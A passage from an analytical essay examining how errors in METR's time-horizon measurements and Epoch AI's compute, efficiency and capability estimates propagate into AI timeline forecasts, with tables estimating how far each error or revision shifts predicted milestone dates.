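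The choice of tasks can also change the slope of the trend, as it did when METR switched from TH1 to TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR changed its testing software at the same time, but attributed only a small share of the difference to that. Its main explanation was that the new tasks had a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

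Changing some of the tasks thus shortened the doubling time by a fifth, more than twice as much as any of ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times did. METR considers the new suite better, and the new figure lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval covers what could result from an entirely new set of tasks, and most of TH1.1's tasks were already in TH1.

Re-analyses of the same tasks can't detect this kind of error, though they can rule out others. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* replaces the logistic curve with one that only requires success rates to keep falling as tasks get longer, and gets doubling times of about 111 to 130 days from 18 AIs. This is good evidence that METR's choice of a logistic curve didn't create the trend.

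### Whether the trend is exponential

Even a perfectly measured doubling time would not show whether future doublings will take as long as past ones. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) used item-response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI together, allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Moss then fitted four curves for how ability changes over time, and all four matched the TH1.1 data about equally well.

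| Growth curve | Average date for a one-month time horizon | Average date for a 125-year time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss takes the AI Futures Project's threshold for an Automated Coder to be a time horizon of 125 years. The forecast date for reaching it differs by two and a half years depending on whether growth is steady or accelerating, and the data provide almost no basis for choosing between the two. A METR researcher replied that including older AIs, back to GPT-2 in 2019, would probably favour steady growth or a power law that accelerates slightly. Moss added the older AIs and refitted the curves, which still fitted about equally well.

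The same study claimed that METR's 80% time horizons were about ten times too long. Moss distinguished between a task of typical difficulty for its length and one picked at random. Some tasks are far harder than others of the same length, and these lower an AI's average success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes. Moss estimated 21 minutes for typical tasks and less than one minute for tasks picked at random.

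Moss withdrew the statement that METR had measured typical tasks after METR's researchers answered that their curve already includes easy and hard tasks at each length, which brings it closer to the random-task figure. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss's results probably differed because Moss treated researchers' guesses about human times as measurements, which makes tasks of the same length look more varied than they are. In any case, switching from typical to random tasks delayed Moss's dates for a one-month time horizon by only 11 to 20 months.

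A more basic objection is that METR's method produces an exponential trend almost automatically. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) argues that because METR fits a logistic curve, an AI that solves one more task than its predecessor will almost certainly continue the trend, especially since METR mostly adds AIs that it expects to set a record. The logistic curve helps explain why solving another long task multiplies the time horizon instead of adding a few minutes, but it can't explain why the gains arrived at a steady pace. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates to fit the curves, so the timing comes from the AIs themselves.

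### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Nathan Witkin's critique in Transformer is mainly about what the time horizon means. Witkin thinks METR's human baselines are weak and its tasks too unlike real jobs to support claims that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a test, and Witkin noted that no model scored above 30% on the messier half.

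In a note for METR, Kwa acknowledges that the tasks are better defined than much real work and that top engineers would finish them faster than the people METR timed. Kwa says the problem is hard to fix because if a program can grade a task, an AI company can train on similar ones. To build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world ability, METR would have to make them more realistic than the companies' own training tasks. Kwa defends METR's baseline choices as reasonable and consistent but accepts that other conventions could change time horizons by more than a quarter. For instance, using the ordinary average of people's times would raise the human times by about 25%.

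Kwa's defence supports METR's trend better than it supports the time horizons themselves. If messy work is always, say, ten times harder than METR's tasks, the time horizons are too long for that work but the doubling time is still right. But companies train their AIs on gradable problems, so performance on those could also grow faster than performance on everything else, and re-analysing gradable tasks would not reveal it. Outside METR's suite, how long a task takes humans may not predict how hard it is for AIs. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and an AI's success rate, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

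Defenders of METR's graph often reply that other benchmarks show similar trends. Witkin answered in Transformer that those benchmarks have "too many correlated sources of error" to count as confirmation. Many rely on annotators' guesses about human times, their tasks are no more realistic than METR's, and AI companies tune their models for all of them. Using another benchmark wouldn't remove these errors, because they come from shared methods and incentives rather than shared data.

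The open-ended tasks in TH2 partly met Witkin's objection. On the tasks with checkable answers, the trend continued. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40-hour time horizon would reach a month of work in a little over seven months, around the middle of 2027. That is earlier than any of Moss's average dates, although the two suites may not be on quite the same scale.

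Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No model produced anything useful when asked to design AI tests, but METR's staff still rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on that task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Newsroom America gives the usual explanation, that AI companies can use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) much more easily when they can check the answer automatically. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models did worse on them.

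METR has a doubling time for work that a program can check, but only a few grades for judgment, which can't yet support a trend. An Automated Coder might need to do mostly checkable work. A Superhuman AI Researcher also has to choose what to study, and a forecaster who applies the 3.6-month doubling time to that ability is assuming something METR hasn't tested.

TH2 also relies even more on guesswork about human times, most of which are estimates. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' update describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure", and the human times are a large part of the reason.

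### How far each error moves a date

A simple extrapolation shows which of these errors matter most. If today's time horizon is h, the milestone needs a time horizon of H, and each doubling takes d months, then

months to the milestone = d × log₂(H / h)

A time horizon of 12 hours has to double about 7.4 times to reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. Starting from February 2026, that would take about 30 months (until mid-2028) if the horizon doubles every four months, or 52 months (until mid-2030) if it doubles every seven.

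| Error | Shift at a 4-month doubling time | Shift at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon 25% too high (the largest effect of the fitting mistake) | 1 month | 2 months |
| Time horizon includes public tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3 months | 5 months |
| Time horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 (human times) | 5 months | 8 months |
| Doubling time wrong by 10% | 3 months | 5 months |
| Doubling time wrong by 26% (the gap between TH1 and TH1.1) | 8 months | 14 months |

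Errors in the measured time horizon change the forecast date surprisingly little, because an error of a factor of two shifts it by only one doubling time. At four months per doubling, the date would be 5 months later if Claude Opus 4.6's true time horizon were 5.3 hours, the bottom of its 95% interval, and 10 months earlier if it were 66 hours, the top. Assuming seven months per doubling instead of four delays the date by 22 months, and that choice depends mostly on which years the trend includes. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting from four months, the forecast would shrink from 30 months to 22.

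Errors in slope also shift the forecast date more for more distant milestones, while errors in level shift it by the same amount at any distance. For a milestone at 125 years of work, about 14 doublings away, a 26% error in the doubling time would shift the date by 15 months at the faster rate, compared with 5 months for a factor of 2.3 in the time horizon.

Forecasters also have to guess the target H, and they can be wrong. A target ten times higher adds 13 months at the faster rate. The gap between test tasks and real work also delays the milestone. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolations from METR's scale are 33 times longer than the 80% time horizon OpenAI finds in its own work. A constant ratio would delay a milestone by about 20 months, but if the ratio kept growing, METR's doubling time would be the wrong one to use.

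The errors that affect a forecast depend on how the forecaster uses METR's data. METR's choice of tasks can bias the doubling time, and anyone who extends the trend over several years carries that error forward and can't remove it by fitting a better curve. The same error affects the AI Futures Model, because it matches the growth in time horizons to the growth in effective compute. These forecasts would barely change if METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans were all wrong by the same factor.

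Prediction markets that settle on METR's figures depend on the level of the time horizon. Switching between reasonable curves had changed Claude Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon by a factor of two. The Mythos preview settled the three-hour question by a margin of six minutes, so METR's choice of curve could easily have decided it.

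## Errors in Epoch's compute, efficiency and capability data

Forecasters who avoid METR's time horizons often use Epoch AI's figures on compute, algorithmic efficiency and capability. Epoch's recent efficiency estimates draw on its compute and capability data, so an error in either also affects the efficiency estimates.

### Compute that companies don't disclose

If a company publishes a language model's size and the amount of text it learned from, estimating the compute is easy. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) to produce an output, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. So

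training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those are counted. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the institute prefers to calculate training compute this way when it has the details.

Otherwise, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they actually reach. OpenAI reported that training the largest version of ImageGPT took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip, which can do up to 125 trillion operations a second. Epoch assumed 30% utilisation and got 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Large training runs usually reach 30% to 50%, so a wrong guess about utilisation changes the estimate by less than a factor of two. Errors in the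 number of chips or the length of the run can change it much more.

For the most secretive companies, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows, and reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate was 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-V2 and about a third too low for Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

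Five of the seven test results were too high. The sample is small, but improving algorithms would produce this bias, because a newer model can match an older model's score with less compute. To limit this bias, Epoch compared the undisclosed models only with fairly efficient ones, and declined to use the method on Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model was too recent.

Each entry in the database has a confidence grade. A "Confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth 90% of the time, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31. The top of a Speculative range is therefore nearly 1,000 times the bottom.

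The models that matter most to forecasters tend to have the least reliable compute estimates. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and graded their estimates on a separate scale. It rated nine as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries had no number. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had made 19 of the 33 models, none of which had a high-precision estimate. The situation has hardly improved since. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, the three companies no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems. Both of Epoch's direct methods for estimating compute rely on those inputs.

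Some of Epoch's estimates also depend on other estimates. Epoch estimated GPT-4's compute from second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. When the company Inflection then said that its 2.5 model had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, Epoch had to calculate the model's compute from its own guess about GPT-4. It used a figure slightly higher than the result, because an earlier and weaker Inflection model had used more compute than the calculation gave for 2.5.

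### From single models to a growth rate

Errors in the figures for individual models distort a trend less, because many of them cancel out. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Suppose its figures were right at the start of a six-year period but all three times too high at the end. True growth would then be about 4.2-fold a year, and a 10,000-fold increase would take 6.5 years instead of 5.7, so even this large error would add less than a year.

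The choice of models can distort a trend much more. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues looked at more models over a longer period and found a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year. Compute would grow about 200,000-fold in five years at OpenAI's rate, but only about 1,000-fold at the slower rate, which would take nearly nine years to reach 200,000-fold. A forecast that used the faster rate to date a milestone five years away would therefore have been almost four years too early, even if everything else in it was right.

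According to Epoch AI, its database began as the dataset for the 2022 report *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. That report corrected one shared figure, and its dataset became the source of the next. The database has better coverage than OpenAI had, but its trends still depend on someone's judgment about which models to include. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists criteria for a "notable" model, including many citations, a record score, a million monthly users, or a training cost above $1 million. When a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch usually records the version that used the most compute. A 2024 estimate put compute growth for notable models at 4.1-fold a year, somewhat slower than the fivefold rate for leading language models.

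More training compute also no longer guarantees a better model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI improved GPT-5 by doing more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text, on a smaller model. A forecaster who tracked only the training compute of OpenAI's releases would have mistaken GPT-5 for a step backwards.

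### What better algorithms contribute

Researchers can in principle count operations, but they have to infer the contribution of algorithms from whatever improvement the extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the economic growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. Any error in the other terms ends up in what is left over.

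In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho describes two ways to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The simpler one is to choose a level of capability and track how much less compute successive models need to reach it. With few models, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, efficiency would increase about 244 million times in a year. The other way is to fit an equation relating capability to compute and time across many models, which gives more stable estimates but depends on the equation being right.

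Ho and other researchers used the second approach in 2024 to produce what became the standard estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they studied 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 and concluded that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. After an update to the data, the central estimate stayed at around threefold a year, but the range widened to 1.5 to 64.

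The wider range has been cited less often than the original estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for gains of two- to sixfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth rates of hardware, spending and algorithms to estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. It uses 1.5 for hardware and 2.5 for spending, which leaves about 2.7 for algorithms, the same as the 2024 estimate.

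Ho now has doubts about that work. The equation assumed that every company had equally good algorithms at any given date, which Ho calls "clearly false". The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption alone, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than estimated. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that one developer can need 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. It also found that algorithmic progress common to all developers improved efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period it covered, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold.

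Experiments posed a bigger challenge to the 2024 work, which implied that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Together, the improvements made a model 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7, so the gains overlapped. Other inventions taken from the literature added less than a factor of ten, for a total below 100.

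Gundlach and colleagues attribute the missing factor to inventions that save more compute in larger training runs. The most important was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. In small runs, the transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data made up 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale.

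If they are right, much of the apparently steady flow of new algorithms was companies getting more out of two old ones by spending more on compute. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from models with at most 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also left out post-training and most improvements in data, which Ho thinks may account for the bulk of recent gains.

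Epoch's newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models into a single capability scale, an early form of the ECI. It used families of models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone. It then attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to algorithms and data, and got a gain of sixfold a year. But there was enough data for only three families, and the estimate varied between them, with Llama 2 implying fourfold a year and Llama 3.1 twentyfold.

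Estimates from outside Epoch fall both above and below Epoch's range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* used the simpler method, measuring how quickly other models catch up with a level of capability. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, held the amount of data and model size fixed and found only a 1.6-fold gain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of running open models that reach a given benchmark score, rather than training compute. After allowing for cheaper hardware, it attributes a threefold yearly gain to algorithms.

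| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, at fixed data and model size | 1.6x | not given |
| The 2024 estimate, with updated data | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| *The Price of Progress*, for running models | 3x | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, from benchmarks | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Ho's personal best guess in 2026 | 10x | 2x to 50x (80% interval) |
| MIRI, for catching up | 60x | not given |

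Ho doubts it is a coincidence that different methods all point to efficiency gains of several times a year. That seems fair, but the estimates share more data than they appear to. MIRI and Ho and colleagues both took their compute figures from Epoch, so errors in those figures for a few important models would change both results. The price-based estimate is the better check because it doesn't need Epoch's compute figures, although a model that is cheaper to run is not always cheaper to train.

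Epoch AI infers some models' compute from their benchmark scores, which requires assuming how efficient those models are. An efficiency estimate based on these figures therefore reproduces that assumption. Epoch marks the entries and advises people to exclude them from such analyses, but this leaves out some of the most capable models.

### How an efficiency error moves a forecast

If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency twofold, effective compute grows eightfold a year, and gaining six orders of magnitude takes about 6.6 years. It takes about 5.6 years if efficiency grows threefold a year, and about 3.7 years if it grows tenfold, which is Ho's figure.

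This error fully affects forecasts that get their compute requirement from another source, such as the comparison with the human brain in Cotra's 2020 report. Ho cites an argument by the blogger Scott Alexander that the report's median of 2050 may have been more than a decade too late because the report underestimated software progress.

The AI Futures Model works differently, since its developers set the requirement by matching past time horizons to past effective compute. Suppose a milestone is Y years away if AI keeps improving at its past pace. A modeler who fits ability to effective compute will conclude that reaching it takes Y times the yearly growth in effective compute that went with past progress, measured in logarithms. The time needed is therefore

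years = Y × log(past compute growth × efficiency gain) / log(future compute growth × efficiency gain)

If compute keeps growing at the same rate, the two logarithms are equal and the efficiency gain cancels out. A modeler who overestimates efficiency will overestimate how fast effective compute is growing, but also how much of it the milestone needs.

The error comes back if compute growth changes. This table assumes past compute growth of fourfold a year and a milestone that is four years away at the past pace:

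| Future growth in compute | Efficiency 2x a year | Efficiency 3x a year | Efficiency 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 2x a year | 6.0 years | 5.5 years | 4.9 years |
| None | 12.0 years | 9.0 years | 6.4 years |

Faster research would also undo the cancellation. If algorithmic efficiency improves twofold a year, it supplies a third of the growth in effective compute, and if it improves tenfold, it supplies over 60%. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress without affecting the supply of chips, the four-year wait would shrink to three years in the first case and about two and a half in the second. The efficiency estimate therefore hardly affects forecasts that extend a steady trend, but it matters a good deal if compute runs short or AI speeds up its own development, the two possibilities that forecasters argue about most.

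All of these calculations assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if compute stopped growing, which might not be true if Gundlach and colleagues are right. Suppose the yearly gain fell from threefold to 1.6-fold, a number taken from their estimate at fixed data and model size. The wait in the bottom row would then rise from 9 years to 21. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which new algorithms help only while there is enough compute to take advantage of them, so capability eventually stops rising.

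It also gives a reason to doubt that this would happen. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best in large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With fixed compute, they might look for different ones. Ho adds that AI improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if nearly all gains depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accepts the narrower point that the measured gains would have been much smaller if compute hadn't grown. That point seems well supported, and it makes past efficiency rates a poor guide to a future with scarce chips.

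### How the ECI puts models on one scale

The ECI uses item response theory, the method that Moss applied to METR's tasks. It lets educational testers compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped curve that METR also uses. A model scores 50% on average when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but going from an expected 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on the first and 13 on the second. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of nearly equal ability, and worse at telling apart models far above or below its level.

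Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, which works because many models have taken some of the same benchmarks. If two models never took the same test, a third that shares tests with both can link them. The fit doesn't use release dates or compute, so a steady rise in ECI scores over time can't come from assumptions about either. The units are arbitrary. Adding ten points to every capability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

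Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. Some benchmarks are Epoch's own, such as FrontierMath, and some come from outside leaderboards. For others, including older ones such as MMLU, Epoch relies on scores that the models' developers reported. Developers may pick their best results, and Epoch includes its own benchmarks and those from outside leaderboards partly to limit the effect of this selection.

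METR's time horizons are one of the 59 benchmarks used in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their average influence must be small, but a model needs only four suitable scores to get an ECI, so METR's result could count for much more for some models. An error in METR's tasks can therefore affect the ECI, and a forecaster who uses both the time horizons and the ECI isn't using completely separate data.

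Epoch's capability estimates and METR's time horizons agreed closely when Epoch compared them. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's 2025 data to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested it on the other 40%. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. When the ECI launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because newer models do better on almost everything and any two measures that rise over time will correlate.

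Converting ECI points to time horizons gives a sense of how large the index's statistical errors are. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9. An error of three points equals about 0.6 doublings of the time horizon, or two to three months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Claude Fable 5 scored less than one point higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, which is far too little to tell which model was more capable.

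Ho and colleagues also found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale. METR saw a similar acceleration in its time horizons that year. But Ho and colleagues' detection method also found an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none, so the ECI result would be weak evidence by itself. The match with METR makes it more believable, unless companies had begun to train their models harder for the kinds of tasks that both measures contain.

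Flawed questions are another source of error. Epoch found mistakes in 43% of the problems in the main tiers of FrontierMath's first version, and now rescales the old scores so that 57% counts as full marks. This raises a score of 40.7% to about 71%. AI Digest's forecasters had nearly predicted the published 40.7% for 2025, but that score made AI look much worse at mathematics than it was.

A single score also doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which matters for forecasts of when AI will automate coding. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI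 acceleration?*, Todd says he thinks this version probably contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch's.

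## Whether new data or new assumptions moved the forecasts

An error in METR's or Epoch's figures can distort a forecast only to the extent that the forecast depends on those figures. Revisions offer a way to measure that dependence. When forecasters change only the data or only the model's assumptions, the shift in the predicted date shows how much that change matters. Few revisions change only one of the two, but some come close.

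### Davidson's model with newer inputs

With Davidson's own settings, the 2023 takeoff model gave a date of about 2040 for full automation of the economy, with effective compute in the model growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, or about twelvefold combined. *Takeoff speeds update*, a reworking of the model from around the start of 2025, uses Epoch's figures, which bring the date forward to late 2034.

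The update also replaces the training requirement of 10³⁶ operations, which Davidson had taken from Cotra. It assumes that the best AI systems of late 2024 could handle 2.5% of AI research tasks, and it uses Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% would take about a millionfold increase in effective compute. Extrapolating from the 2024 systems gives a new requirement of 2 × 10³² operations, one five-thousandth of the original.

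| | Davidson's training requirement | Requirement inferred from current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's growth rates | 2040 | 2032 |
| Epoch's growth rates | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that newer data move Davidson's model to the late 2020s or early 2030s, and attributes this to faster progress in compute and algorithms. But Epoch's growth rates alone put the date at 2034. The rest of the shift depends on the 2.5% figure, which was based on METR's RE-Bench results and interviews with AI researchers. The update's author calls this change "more debatable" than the new growth rates, and that seems right.

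The author also credits Epoch's growth rates with about half of the total shift, but that share depends on the order in which the changes are applied. Faster growth moves the forecast five or six years earlier under Davidson's original requirement, but only three or four years earlier under the lower one, because less growth is needed to reach it.

Even entering Epoch's data took some judgment, because the model has no setting for how fast algorithms improve, only for how fast companies add researchers and research compute. The author raised that growth to 2.4-fold a year, which the model converts into a threefold gain in efficiency.

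Other guesses about how much AI could already do gave very different dates. In an aggressive scenario, AI could do 10% of AI research in 2024 and needed less extra compute to do the rest. It would have automated every task by the end of 2026, which is plainly not going to happen. In a conservative scenario, AI started at 1% and needed more extra compute to reach full automation, while compute grew and algorithms improved more slowly. Full automation then came in the mid-2030s.

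### A new model with much the same data

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind AI 2027 with the AI Futures Model. Both relied on METR's time horizons, but the new model's dates for full coding automation were three to five years later. With Lifland's median parameters, the old time-horizon method gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder if the time horizon grew faster than exponentially, and September 2028 if it didn't. The new model gave December 2031. The group's breakdown of the five-year difference from the January 2027 date is approximate:

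| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI's help with research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |
| Revised parameters, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the last item came from METR's new measurements, which showed 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. New data on AI's abilities therefore account for about an eighth of the revision. The projections of compute and staff may also reflect new information, but most of the delay came from changed assumptions about how research works. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would keep improving twice as fast. In the new model, improvements get harder to find, so the same doubling produces less improvement.

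The forecasters' own views moved less than their model did. When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, although the two methods gave August 2027 and December 2028 with his parameters. His date was later because he expected unknown mistakes to make the models' dates too early. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his median for AI that matches top experts at almost everything moved from 2031 in April 2025 to the start of 2035 in January 2026. Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Several newspapers made the change look bigger by comparing the year the group had thought most likely, 2027, with its new medians.

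### Several changes at once in early 2026

By April, the forecast dates had shifted in the opposite direction. Kokotajlo and colleagues had a lot of new data this time, but they also changed their judgments, and they did not report how much each contributed to the shift.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Task suite | TH1 to TH1.1 | TH1 to TH1.1 |
| Models added | Gemini 3, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 | The same |
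| Current doubling time | 5.5 to 4 months | 5.5 to 4.5 months |
| 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder | 3 years to 1 year | No change listed |
| Median for an Automated Coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Early 2032 to mid-2030 |

A simple extrapolation roughly estimates how much each change moved Kokotajlo's forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes, which has to double about 12.3 times to reach three working years and 10.7 times to reach one. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 moves the forecast 16 to 18 months earlier, depending on the target. Lowering the target from three working years to one moves it another 6 to 9 months earlier. The real model includes other effects, so the totals don't match its results, but the doubling time probably mattered more than the target. Lifland's median moved about as far without a lower target.

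It is harder to say how much of the shorter doubling time came from AI improving. According to the figures in *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, the switch to TH1.1 had cut the doubling time since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3. That reduction is about as large as the forecasters' revision, and it came from measuring with different tasks. The newest models then kept up the faster pace, which might have persuaded the forecasters to shorten their doubling time even if METR had kept its old tasks. Finding out would require testing the new models on the old tasks and rerunning the forecast.

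Claude Opus 4.6 also influenced Kokotajlo's date in more than one way. Its result extended METR's trend and supported a shorter doubling time, and its "impressiveness" led him to lower the target from three years to one. If METR overestimated the model's time horizon, that error could have made his forecast too early in several of these ways, though his impression of the model may have had other sources. The group also pointed to rapid growth in the use of coding agents and to company researchers who expected automated research even sooner.

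In December, Kokotajlo thought that progress on benchmarks would more likely than not slow within a year or two, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. He said he would move his forecast to an earlier date if progress kept its pace. It did, so at least part of his revision was a response to data that he had committed to making beforehand. But he had also mentioned private information that he expected to shorten his forecast within a few months, and outsiders can't tell how much of the revision came from that.

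### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra's January forecast for METR's longest time horizon used no elaborate model, so its revision is easier to analyze. Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks in December. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours, if METR could build tasks long enough to measure it.

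The February result explains only part of the increase from 24 hours to over 100. Ten more months at METR's long-run rate, one doubling every 196 days, would raise the time horizon from 12 hours to about 35, which was inside Cotra's original range. At the rate since 2023, it would reach 60. Only at the rate since 2024, one doubling every 89 days, would it pass 100, reaching about 128. Most of the increase therefore came from assuming that the recent pace would last.

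Cotra had other reasons to expect more. METR's suite contained 19 software tasks that would take a person over eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, both precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

There was also a theoretical reason. People can break most year-long projects into shorter pieces, so an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage far longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself. If so, the time horizon would soon start to grow faster than exponentially. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

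Cotra's forecast for a more distant milestone, the full automation of AI research, hardly moved. In January, Cotra gave it a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026. Other forecasters thought this was a bit high, but after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra again felt that 10% was about right. Full automation would also require research judgment and creativity, and AI still seemed worse at these than human researchers.

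### The dispute over accelerating growth

In June 2025, a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model. One of its main objections was that the early dates depended heavily on an assumption of accelerating growth that had little support from METR's data or the AI Futures Project's arguments. The project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts some of the criticisms but rejects this one.

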